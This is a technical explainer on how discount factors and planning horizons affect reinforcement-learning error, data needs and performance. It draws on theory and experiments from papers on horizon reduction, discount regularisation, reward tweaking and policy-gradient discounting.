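The total difference ε_T counts misplaced probability twice, once where the model has too little and once where it has too much, so the misplaced share is ε_T/2. The value of the state the model predicts can differ from that of the correct state by up to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value. After discounting this by γ and adding the reward error ε_R, the one-step error is up to ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)). Because this error can recur at every step, the bound on the total error is larger by another factor of 1/(1−γ).

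Suppose an income of 1 per step is permanent, but the model assigns a 1% chance that it ends after each step. The misplaced probability is 0.01.

| γ | True value | Value in the model | Actual error | Simulation lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

At γ = 0.999, the lemma allows for an error ten times the largest possible value. Lobel and Parr trace this to the way the usual proof adds up probabilities. It lets the model misplace another 1% on every step, which after 200 steps makes 200%. But the model can only misplace probability that it hasn't misplaced already. At least 0.99ᵗ of the probability is still in the right place after t steps, or 37% after 100 steps. Counting this way gives a new bound,

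1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)),

which matches the actual errors in the table. No smaller bound can hold in general, because the table is an instance of the example that Lobel and Parr use to show that theirs is tight.

In this example, the model's mistake has the same effect as a lower discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.99 whose model predicts a 1% risk where there is none values the income as if γ were 0.9801. Overlooking a real 1% risk produces an error of the same size in the opposite direction, so the agent overvalues the distant future.

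These bounds apply to the value of one fixed policy. An agent that finds the best policy in its model and then follows it in the real environment can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the policy that is best in the real environment and overestimate the value of the one the agent picks.

### Whether a distant reward stands out from the error

A higher γ gives a distant reward more weight, but it also lets more error into the value. Consider two actions that differ only in a reward of 1 that arrives k steps later. This reward changes the value by γᵏ, while a persistent error of ε per step can change it by up to ε/(1−γ). The ratio of the two is

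γᵏ(1−γ)/ε.

Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives k(1−γ) = γ, so the ratio is highest at γ = k/(k+1), where the effective horizon is k+1 steps. The ratio there is about 1/(e·k·ε), where e is now the number 2.718. For k = 300 and ε = 0.01:

| γ | Effect of the reward | Worst-case error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9967 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.07 |
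| 0.9999 | 0.97 | 100 | 0.01 |

Even with the best γ, the worst-case error is about eight times as large as the effect of the reward. With an error of 0.01 per step, the effect of a reward difference of 1 can exceed the worst-case error only if the reward is at most 36 steps away.

This is an illustration, because it compares a real difference with the worst possible error. Errors shared by all actions cancel, and if the two actions soon lead to the same states, only the errors before that point matter. But errors that overvalue the wrong action and undervalue the right one could double the worst-case error. The error per step may also depend on γ, since a network fitting values near 1,000 will probably make larger errors than one fitting values near 10.

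Lowering γ reduces the error but also changes the agent's objective. In *Short-to-Long*, Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) look for a way to get some of the benefit without changing the objective. They start from the observation that value estimates keep changing during training, and that a change k steps ahead shifts the current target by γᵏ times its size. At k = 32, this factor is 21 times smaller for γ = 0.9 than for γ = 0.99, so a learner with a short horizon has steadier targets.

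One method trains four networks side by side, with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal features to the next longer one, but the longer network's errors don't change the shorter one. Only the 100-step network (γ = 0.99) chooses actions, so the agent's objective stays the same. The method improved the typical result in 40 of 57 Atari games and raised the average final score from 0.93 to 1.06 times the human level. When all four networks used γ = 0.99, the score was 0.06 lower, so the shorter horizons seem to account for nearly half of the gain.

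### A billion steps of data and a combination lock

More data and larger networks should reduce ε. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They used four difficult tasks with simulated robots. In one, an arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, an arm presses buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out, and in the fourth, a humanoid finds its way through a giant maze.

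The dataset generated for each task contained up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. To remove other difficulties, the experiments gave the agents the exact positions of objects instead of camera images and left out goals that were too unlike the data.

None of the four standard methods that Park and colleagues tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the amount of data grew. Park and colleagues also took the method that had done best on simpler versions of the tasks and gave it networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters. This helped on some tasks, but the method still failed on the eight cubes. Changing the learning rate, batch size and type of network didn't solve the problem either. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data from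 the same scripts, which suggests that the data was not at fault.

To find the cause, they built a much simpler task, a combination lock with H states in a row and two actions. In each state, one action is correct and moves the agent forward, and the other returns it to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version that uses 64-step returns, training a neural network with each. Both had to learn the same Q-values, and the data covered the whole lock evenly.

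As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The two had similar temporal-difference errors, but the one-step learner's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and this error grew with distance from the end. Fujimoto and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which values nearly satisfy the Bellman equation but are still far off. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates helped the one-step learner little or not at all.

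These experiments used γ = 1, so the damage came from the number of bootstraps, not from discounting. In a lock with 4,096 states, information from the end has to pass through about 4,096 one-step updates to reach the start, but only about 64 updates of 64 steps each. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the values at the start would be off by about 41 with one-step updates and 0.64 with 64-step updates. A discount factor below 1 would have limited the build-up, but it would also have reduced the weight of the goal at the start.

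The learner also has to make its finest distinctions near the start of the lock, where its values are least accurate. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so its Q-value is 1 lower than that of the correct action. In the 1,000th state, a wrong action wastes 1,000 steps. Some of the error must be the same for both actions and cancel when they are compared, but the drop in performance shows that too little of it did.

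On many of the robot tasks, n-step returns improved both the final performance and the benefit from more data, with the same network size. A second change split the policy into one part that chooses a subgoal and another that works out how to reach it. This helped on different tasks, including the one with eight cubes. Park and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called SHARSA. It proposes several subgoals that resemble those in the data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates how the recorded behaviour moved towards such subgoals. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks.

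These results are good evidence that long chains of bootstraps limit learning even when data is plentiful. However, no method mastered all four tasks, and using two levels shortens the chain but doesn't eliminate it. Adding up rewards from the data also assumes that the recorded behaviour was close to optimal over short stretches. Splitting the policy helped even when the agent only imitated the data and learned no values, so errors in value can't be the whole explanation.

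### Why distant goals are harder to learn from

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) describe another such problem in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*. Agents that must reach many different goals often learn by relabelling. The training algorithm takes a state that the agent reached later in a recording, treats it as if it had been the goal all along, and uses the recorded actions as examples of how to reach it.

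The further away this goal is, the less information it may give about the first action. If three cubes end up in their places, the agent could have moved them in up to six orders, so the final arrangement doesn't show which cube it picked up first. A goal only a few steps after the first action, when one cube is in place, does show which cube that was. Zhou and colleagues prove that, once the current state is known, the information a future state gives about the current action never increases with distance. The agent reaches the distant state through the nearer one, so the distant state can't add any information about the action that the nearer one lacks.

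With γ below 1, the values of different actions also differ less when the goal is far away. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, wasting one step at distance d lowers the value by γᵈ(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this is 0.009 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.0005 for one 300 steps away.

To separate this problem from the difficulty of long tasks, Zhou and colleagues tested their trained agents with a perfect planner that always supplied a subgoal a fixed, short distance ahead. Among agents trained by pure imitation, those trained on distant goals still did much worse than those trained on near ones. Training on distant goals also hurt the performance of agents that used reinforcement learning, but less. Agents trained on more distant goals generally reacted less to the goal and more to the current state, even when the goal was close.

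The effect depends on the mix of goals as well as the longest distance, since some agents trained on both near and distant goals still did well. Zhou and colleagues also trained a long-horizon agent to match how strongly a short-horizon agent's actions respond to its inputs. This improved performance across 16 environments, especially in tasks with several objects. The result supports their explanation and means that accurate values alone may not make an agent good at pursuing distant goals.

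### Accurate predictions and poor plans

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) reports a case where choosing the model with the smallest one-step error, as the simulation lemma might suggest, would have been a mistake. Singh reproduced LeWorldModel, which learns to predict the result of an action and then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The task was to move a point through two rooms connected by a door. The one-step errors below are relative to predicting that nothing moves, and the goal is either 25 or 100 steps ahead in a recording.

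| Model | One-step error | Goal 25 ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | none | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate models produced better plans for near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, plans from the two more accurate models ended further from the goal on average than random actions did, because the plans tended to overshoot.

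This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which applies only when the error is bounded for every state and action. Singh measured an average over recorded situations, and a planner may choose actions that lead to unusual ones. The lemma also bounds only the worst case, so a model with a smaller error can still do worse in practice.

The experiment can't show that accuracy itself caused the overshooting. The two models that overshot used three past frames as input, while the other used one. Singh trained each version only once and tested on 50 episodes per condition. The distant goals were also unusual, since nearly all came from recordings in which the original agent ran out of time before reaching its target. The planner considered only 25 steps at a time, so the distant goals tested repeated short plans more than predictions over 100 steps. The result does show that one-step accuracy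 is an unreliable way to choose a model for long tasks.

### Horizon-free learning in theory

Theorists have shown that a long horizon needn't make a problem much harder to learn. They usually measure difficulty by the number of episodes an agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best one, where ε now stands for the loss that the designer accepts. They cap the total reward in an episode at 1, however many steps H it has, so that short and long tasks can be compared fairly.

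In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes must still grow in proportion to H. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this for MDPs with a limited number of states and actions in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). In their method, the number of episodes grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, and the logarithm doubles when H rises from 1,000 to a million.

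This algorithm avoids Bellman updates. It starts with a finite list of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for any MDP of the given size. It also stores every observed outcome of each action in each state. To test a new policy, it simulates an episode from these stored outcomes, using each one only once. It collects a new episode only when the simulation is too likely to run out of outcomes. It can therefore use the same experience to test a huge number of policies, but the computing time grows exponentially.

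Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, removed this obstacle with an efficient algorithm that does use Bellman updates. With S states and A actions, it needs about

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches the minimum for tasks that last a single step.

This is compatible with the earlier bounds because they take the error per step as given, while the theory describes how much experience the agent needs to make that error small. A longer episode gives the agent more observations of the same few states, so its estimates improve faster. The return also always lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 for any H. The uncertainty about what happens next at each step contributes to this variance, and because the total is bounded, the contribution per step must be smaller on average in a longer episode.

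Later work removed H from the bounds completely. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) did so first, but the number of episodes it requires grows exponentially with the number of states. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total loss over K episodes by about √(SAK) + S⁸A³. The first term is the best possible, but with 10 states and 2 actions the second is already 800 million. Since no episode can lose more than 1, the bound is informative only after more than 800 million episodes. For any realistic horizon, the logarithm in the earlier result of Zhang and colleagues weakens the bound much less than this second term does.

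These results haven't solved the practical problem, because the algorithms keep a separate record for each state and the number of states often grows with the horizon. The combination lock, for example, has as many states as steps, so going from 256 steps to 4,096 multiplies the first term of Zhang and colleagues' bound by 16 and the second by 256. Such records are useless for a language model whose state is the entire history. Researchers have extended horizon-free results to some kinds of function approximation, but most of the work covers tables or linear models, according to *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025).

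The theory also deals mainly with errors from too little data. Park and colleagues' network got the values wrong on the combination lock, although ordinary value iteration with a table would have solved it exactly from the same data. They leave open whether deep reinforcement learning can make use of the horizon-free results.

The theory's measure of accuracy also makes long tasks look easier. If a task has 1,000 steps with rewards of up to 1 each, scaling the maximum total down to 1 turns a loss of one full reward into a loss of 0.001. To lose no more than this, an agent needs ε = 0.001, which makes 1/ε² a million.

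In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compared several earlier theoretical bounds with the actual performance of deep reinforcement learning in 155 deterministic environments of 10 to 200 steps, mostly short versions of video games. The bounds were poor at predicting where learning would succeed. A better predictor was whether the best first action is also the one that does best if the agent acts at random afterwards. PPO, a widely used algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where this was true, and in 15 of the other 51.

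Laidlaw and colleagues measure how many steps an agent has to look ahead before random play reveals the best action. They call this number the "effective horizon", a term also used for a different quantity, 1/(1−γ). By their measure, a 200-step task can be easy if good actions soon make a visible difference. A much shorter task can be hard if only a precise sequence of actions earns a reward.

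## Why planning over a shorter horizon than the task can work better

A designer may care about the reward an agent collects over the next 100 steps. If the agent has little data or can only approximate values, it often collects more of that reward by planning as if only the next five or ten steps mattered than by planning with an effective horizon of 100 steps.

The agent picks a policy using a planning discount, γ, and the designer judges that policy in the real environment using a fixed evaluation discount, γ_eval.

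Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, X and Y. X gives an immediate reward of 1 and Y gives 0.5. Either action then leads with probability 0.5 to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, and otherwise to a bad state that gives no reward. X is therefore better by 0.5. The agent knows the rewards but has to estimate the probabilities from two trials of each action.

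At γ = 0.9, reaching the good state is worth 9. If Y happens to reach it one more time than X does, Y's estimated value rises by 4.5 relative to X's, and the agent wrongly picks Y. The agent makes this mistake 31% of the time. At γ = 0.4, reaching the good state is worth 0.67, so the agent picks Y only if both trials of Y succeed and both trials of X fail, which happens 6% of the time.

Now suppose that Y always leads to the good state. With γ_eval = 0.9, Y is worth 9.5 and X is worth 5.5. An agent that plans at γ = 0.4 picks X even if it knows the exact probabilities, and loses 4 in value. The short horizon that protected the agent from noise in the first case now makes it give too little weight to a real difference in later rewards.

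### The planning-horizon bound

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, put both effects into one bound. Their agent has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. It builds a model from the observed frequencies and follows the policy that is best in that model at discount γ. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and R. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent's loss compared with the best policy, judged at γ_eval, is at most

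R(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R/(1−γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) ).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later reward. Lowering the discount from γ_eval to γ reduces the weight on a reward at step t by (γ_eval)ᵗ − γᵗ. Summed over all steps, this reduction is 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), so in terms of effective horizons the first term is R(H_eval − H).

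The second term is the loss from overfitting, which means fitting the policy to chance patterns in the data. The value of the next state lies between 0 and RH, so an average over n outcomes can be off by an amount proportional to RH/√n. As in the simulation lemma, this error can recur on every step, which gives the second factor of H. Choosing between policies doubles the total.

With R = 1 and the number of candidate policies held fixed, the bound has the form

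(H_eval − H) + cH²/√n.

Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives H = √n/(2c), so the best planning horizon grows with the square root of the amount of data. For c = 1 and H_eval = 100:

| n | Best H | Planning γ | Cost of ignoring later reward | Cost of overfitting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 95 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.98 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

With a hundred times as much data, the best horizon is ten times as long. The agent should use the full horizon of 100 steps only once it has 40,000 outcomes for each action in each state.

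These figures are useful for showing that less data favours a shorter horizon, but not as actual settings. With ten states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies counted, c is about 5.2, and the formula gives a horizon of less than one step at n = 100. The bound is also a weak guarantee, because it only limits the loss to 97.5 when no policy can lose more than 100 here.

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the number of candidate policies, |Π|. At γ = 0 there is only one (if no rewards tie), which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. The set never shrinks as γ rises, and near γ = 1 it contains at least 256 of the 1,024 policies in the ten-state case. They therefore compare γ to settings that limit model complexity in ordinary statistics. But in this small case, most of the overfitting term comes from errors building up over the horizon. Going from one policy to all 1,024 raises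 the term by only about 40%, while going from H = 1 to H = 100 raises H² by a factor of 10,000.

### Tetris and random MDPs

Researchers had seen this effect in practice before anyone proved this bound. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) trained a Tetris player with approximate value iteration, which replaces the table of values with a formula based on features of the board. A cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. The player cleared about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1, but slightly more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88. Clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, so a player with an effective horizon of six to eight pieces survived for about 50,000 pieces.

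Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain why a shorter planning horizon can work better by using standard error bounds, in which approximation error grows with the cube of the horizon. They then showed that these bounds greatly overestimate the error near γ = 1, where the true error grows no faster than the horizon.

The paper's second explanation is that approximation errors occur on every step but cleared lines don't, so a lower discount factor removes more error than reward. That is plausible, but if γ_eval is assumed to be 0.99, the paper's inequality predicts a gain only when the approximation error is at least 0.4 times the effective horizon, which is very large. Tetris probably also suits short horizons for the simpler reason that a low board without holes is good for both the next eight pieces and the next thousand.

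Jiang and colleagues tested their theory on 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, with γ_eval = 0.99. They gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. As the planning discount γ rose, the chosen policy looked steadily better in the agent's model, but its loss in the real MDP fell and then rose. The best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it increased with the amount of data in almost every MDP.

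Those are horizons of two or three steps for a 100-step objective. Random MDPs make this look easier than it often is, because each action leads at random to one of five of the ten states, so the effect of a choice fades quickly. The averages are also imprecise because the experiment broke ties between equally good discount factors at random.

A shorter horizon also helped when the model was accurate but the agent had too little computing time to search it fully. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, Jiang and colleagues varied how many runs the agent could simulate before each move. Planning a moderate number of steps ahead always beat planning further, and the best depth grew as the number of simulations increased from 5,000 to 100,000.

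The same pattern appears in *partially observable* problems, where the agent can't see the full state. *Improving Offline Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs by Reducing Discount Factors* reports that planning with a lower discount factor significantly improved performance, measured at the original discount, for planners that work with states instead of the agent's beliefs about them. One of these planners, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. It therefore overestimates later rewards, which may explain why giving them less weight helps.

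To choose γ in practice, Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation. The agent uses part of its data to plan a policy for each of several values of γ. It then evaluates each policy at γ_eval in a model built from the rest of the data, and keeps the γ whose policy does best. In their random MDPs, this method came close to the best fixed γ at every data size, even though a model built from a small validation set gives biased value estimates.

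### A lower discount as a penalty on large values

TD learning builds no model, so the argument about planning in a wrong model doesn't apply to it directly. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalent. A regulariser is anything that keeps a learner from fitting its data too closely, often a penalty on large numbers. They showed that one-step TD learning at a lower γ makes the same updates as TD learning at γ_eval with the penalty

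λV(s)², where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ),

provided that the rewards are multiplied by γ_eval/γ and the step size by γ/γ_eval.

For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards grow by a factor of 1.1 and λ is 0.05. The gradient of the penalty is 2λV(s), so each update pulls V(s) towards zero by 0.1V(s), times the step size. If an agent earns 1 on every step, its estimate settles where

1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0,

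which gives V = 10. That is the value of this income at γ = 0.9. Scaling the rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so it is the penalty that changes behaviour.

To see when the penalty helps, Amit and colleagues estimated the values of a fixed policy in random 4×4 grids from one to eight recorded runs of 50 steps. When there were few runs, a lower γ brought the estimates closer to the true values at γ_eval = 0.99. In other tests, a lower γ helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent took so long to move through the whole grid that a short recording showed only part of it.

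They also compared lowering γ with L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on the learner's parameters. In a test where the agent had to learn a policy from little data, the loss was 58 with neither method, 52 with the best lower γ alone, 50 with the best L2 penalty alone, and 47 with the best combination. Lowering γ therefore isn't the only way to get this benefit, and the L2 penalty doesn't change how the agent weighs later rewards.

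In simulated-robot tasks, Amit and colleagues limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer and judged the agents on total reward. With 200,000 steps, γ around 0.99 worked best. With 100,000 steps, a four-legged robot did best at γ = 0.8, a horizon of five steps. The results varied a lot between tasks, and on some tasks the L2 penalty helped more.

### Where the penalty falls, and the goals it hides

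A good regulariser should have its strongest effect where data is scarce. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that lowering the discount factor doesn't work this way. Planning at 0.9 leads to the same best policy as planning at 0.99 in a model where every action in every state has the same 1 in 11 chance of sending the agent to a random state. These jumps add the same amount to the value of every action, so they don't change which action is best. The other 10/11 of the time the model is unchanged, so the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9.

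One can also think of the jumps as imaginary data. At these discount factors, the agent in effect adds one imaginary outcome for every ten real ones, so an action with 10 observed outcomes gets 1 and an action with 1,000 gets 100. Imaginary outcomes therefore make up 9% of the estimate for each action, although the second estimate is far more reliable. If the agent instead added one imaginary outcome per action, that outcome would make up 9% of the first estimate but only 0.1% of the second.

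The TD version has a similar flaw. Amit and colleagues point out that the learner applies the penalty each time it visits a state, so it penalizes rarely visited states less and unvisited states not at all.

The imaginary outcomes are also the same for every action. In River Swim, a test problem where the agent can swim left or try to swim right, this pushes the agent to treat the two actions as more alike than they are.

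Rathnam and colleagues report that, across their test environments, adding the same number of imaginary outcomes to every action works better than lowering γ. They also derive a formula that sets the regularization strength separately for each state and action. The formula worked well for agents that plan with a model, but its model-free versions did worse than a single fixed strength.

Uneven penalties matter less than discounting a goal so heavily that the agent ignores it. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) gives an example in which an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a wall, except in a puddle on the way, where it loses only 0.5 per step. The best policy earns a total of −6.5. When γ is below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends up with −11.

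Suppose the wall is k ordinary steps from the edge of the puddle. Walking there incurs a total discounted penalty of (1−γᵏ)/(1−γ), and staying in the puddle forever incurs 0.5/(1−γ). The agent leaves only if γᵏ is above 0.5, so the wall has to be closer than the half-life. The threshold for γ is 0.71 when k = 2, consistent with the reported figure, and 0.993 when k = 100.

The agent in this example knows the rewards and the layout, so more data wouldn't get it out of the puddle. This problem doesn't arise in Tetris because its rewards keep coming. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* studies which properties of the rewards and transitions limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. A designer who lowers γ relies on such properties, whether or not anyone has checked that they hold.

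### Keeping the short horizon and the long objective

One way out is to change the rewards so that a short-sighted agent does what a far-sighted one would do. Tessler and Mannor call this reward tweaking. For a task of fixed length, they prove that suitable rewards exist. One choice is

r + (1−γ) × (expected optimal value of the next state),

where the optimal value is the undiscounted total still to come. The agent adds γ times that same value when it plans, so together the two parts give it full weight. With these rewards, even an agent with γ = 0 finds its way past the puddle.

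The formula requires the optimal values, which the agent is supposed to learn, so Tessler and Mannor train a network to produce the new rewards. They train it on pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour, adjusting its rewards until the stretch with the higher total real reward also has the higher discounted sum of new rewards.

They tested this on a simulated one-legged robot with episodes of 1,000 steps. The ordinary learner did best at γ = 0.99 and got worse at higher values, where training became unstable. Reward tweaking raised its average score at 0.99 from about 3,200 to about 3,400. It also helped at lower values of γ, but results there varied more between runs because the rewards were harder to learn.

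A 6% gain over five runs is modest evidence. The method also shifts the hard part of the problem, estimating long-term consequences, to the reward network. To save computing time, this network was trained on stretches of at most 100 steps, so it had to extrapolate to the rest of the episode.

Fixed-horizon TD learning drops the discount and learns a separate value for each number of remaining steps. Write V_h(s) for the expected total over the next h steps, with V₀ = 0. The update is

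V_h(s) ← V_h(s) + α(r + V_{h−1}(s′) − V_h(s)).

Each value function learns from the one below it and never from itself, because a network that bootstraps from its own estimates can diverge. Suppose a network with one parameter w values state s at w and the next state at 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. If the agent updates only the value of s, ordinary TD learning at γ = 0.99 moves w towards 1.98w, and any initial error grows without limit. At γ = 0.4 the target is 0.8w, so the error shrinks towards 0. This is another reason why short horizons can make learning easier.

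With fixed horizons, each horizon h has its own parameter. The target for the first parameter is 0, so that parameter converges to 0. The target for the second is then also 0, and the same reasoning applies to every later h.

An agent needs 100 value functions to look 100 steps ahead, although one network can output them all. Errors still add up from one value function to the next. If each one adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, V₁₀₀ is off by 1, the same as the worst case at γ = 0.99. The agent also ignores rewards after step h, and if it always plans over the next h steps, it can keep postponing a reward, like Hutter's agent that never stops waiting. If the task has a known length, planning over the number of steps left avoids both problems.

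Che and colleagues don't change the rewards or the objective. They use short horizons only to build features for the 100-step network that chooses actions. With their four networks kept separate, the average Atari score was 1.06 times the human level. It fell by about 0.10 when errors from longer-horizon networks could also change the shorter-horizon ones. A single network widened to the same total size scored 0.13 lower, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

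In simulated-robot tasks, the method finished ahead in 465 of 720 paired runs, but on average it was behind during the first half of training. Che and colleagues suggest that the short-horizon features have to mature before they are useful. In tests on recorded data, the method improved results on six of nine datasets.

This approach has the broadest experimental support of these, but it does the least to help with distant rewards. The network that chooses actions still uses γ = 0.99, so a goal too far away for an ordinary agent with that discount factor is also too far away for this one.

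## How discounting is set in game-playing agents and language models

The usual γ of 0.99 goes back to DQN, the DeepMind program that learned in the 2010s to play dozens of Atari games from screen images. These games run at 60 frames per second and DQN chose an action on every fourth frame, so its effective horizon of 100 steps lasted less than seven seconds. A reward one minute away kept about 0.01% of its weight. Many Atari games give rewards every few seconds, which probably helps explain why such a short horizon worked.

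Dota 2 needs a longer discount horizon. In this video game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and a match takes about 40 minutes on average. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, made a decision roughly every 0.13 seconds, or about 18,000 per match. OpenAI raised its γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, and *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a higher value of 1 − 1/6300.

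| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 40 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.5% |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 5.7% |

At γ = 0.998, winning had practically no weight at the start of a match, so only nearer rewards, such as those for kills and destroyed towers, could affect how the agent played the opening. Starting with a low γ and raising it as training goes on fits the earlier result that the best planning horizon grows with the amount of data.

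*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a change in behaviour consistent with a longer horizon. Early in training, the agents preferred large group fights to gathering resources for later, and they fell far behind when opponents avoided those fights. As training continued, they gathered resources when behind and fought when ahead. But they were also getting better at everything else, so γ may have contributed little to the change.

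### The missing weight in policy-gradient code

OpenAI Five learned with PPO, which is a policy-gradient method, and most language models now learn with methods of this kind too. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that increases the expected return. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, that direction is the average over episodes of

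Σ γᵗ × ψ(sₜ, aₜ) × Q(sₜ, aₜ),

where ψ(sₜ, aₜ) is the change in parameters that makes action aₜ more likely in state sₜ.

The discount appears twice. Q discounts the rewards that follow an action, and the γᵗ in front discounts the decision itself, because a decision at step t can only affect rewards that are already discounted by at least γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, γᵗ is 0.007 by step 500, so an agent would learn almost nothing about how to act late in a long episode.

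Common code omits the outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight omit it. Only one of the eight papers behind them mentions the omission. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that researchers have often mistaken the result of this omission for the gradient of the discounted return.

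Without the outer discount factor, the policy gradient update is generally not the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas prove this with an example that has two decisions. In the first state, the agent continues with probability p and otherwise ends the episode. If it continues, it earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Its expected discounted return is γpq, so the true slopes are γq for p and γp for q. Dropping the outer factor changes the slope for q to p.

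If an objective had slope γq in p and slope p in q, it would rise by the same amount along every route from p = q = 0 to p = q = 1. Raising p while q is 0 adds nothing, and then raising q adds 1. In the opposite order, the first step again adds nothing and the second adds γ. The totals match only if γ = 1, so no objective has these slopes for any other γ.

The update can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, the agent makes two decisions in a row but has only one parameter, so it must use the same probabilities for both. The second decision also determines a large later reward.

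| Action | Reward for the first decision | Reward for the second decision | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | −2 | 100 |
| a₂ | −1 | 2 | −100 |

At γ = 0, only immediate rewards count. Action a₁ earns 2 more than a₂ at the first decision, but a₂ earns 4 more at the second, so the update drives the agent towards always choosing a₂. This gives it the lowest possible discounted return, −1, and the lowest possible total, −99. The correct update would ignore the second decision, so the agent would learn to choose a₁ and earn a total of 99. A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist at 0.99 or higher if the episode is long enough.

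In practice, leaving out the factor often helps. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary PPO, which omits the factor, with a version that restores it, on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better on eight, even when scored by discounted return.

To find out why, they reversed the sign of the reward once γᵗ had fallen below 0.05, around step 300 at γ = 0.99. These late rewards barely affected the discounted return, but ordinary PPO still learned the wrong behaviour from them and lost by a large margin on 10 of the 12 tasks. Another version used the late steps only to train the shared layers of the network, which extract features of the state. With the original rewards, this version roughly matched ordinary PPO on five of the eight tasks that PPO had won. Late experience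 therefore seems to help mainly because the network learns useful features from it, provided that late situations resemble early ones.

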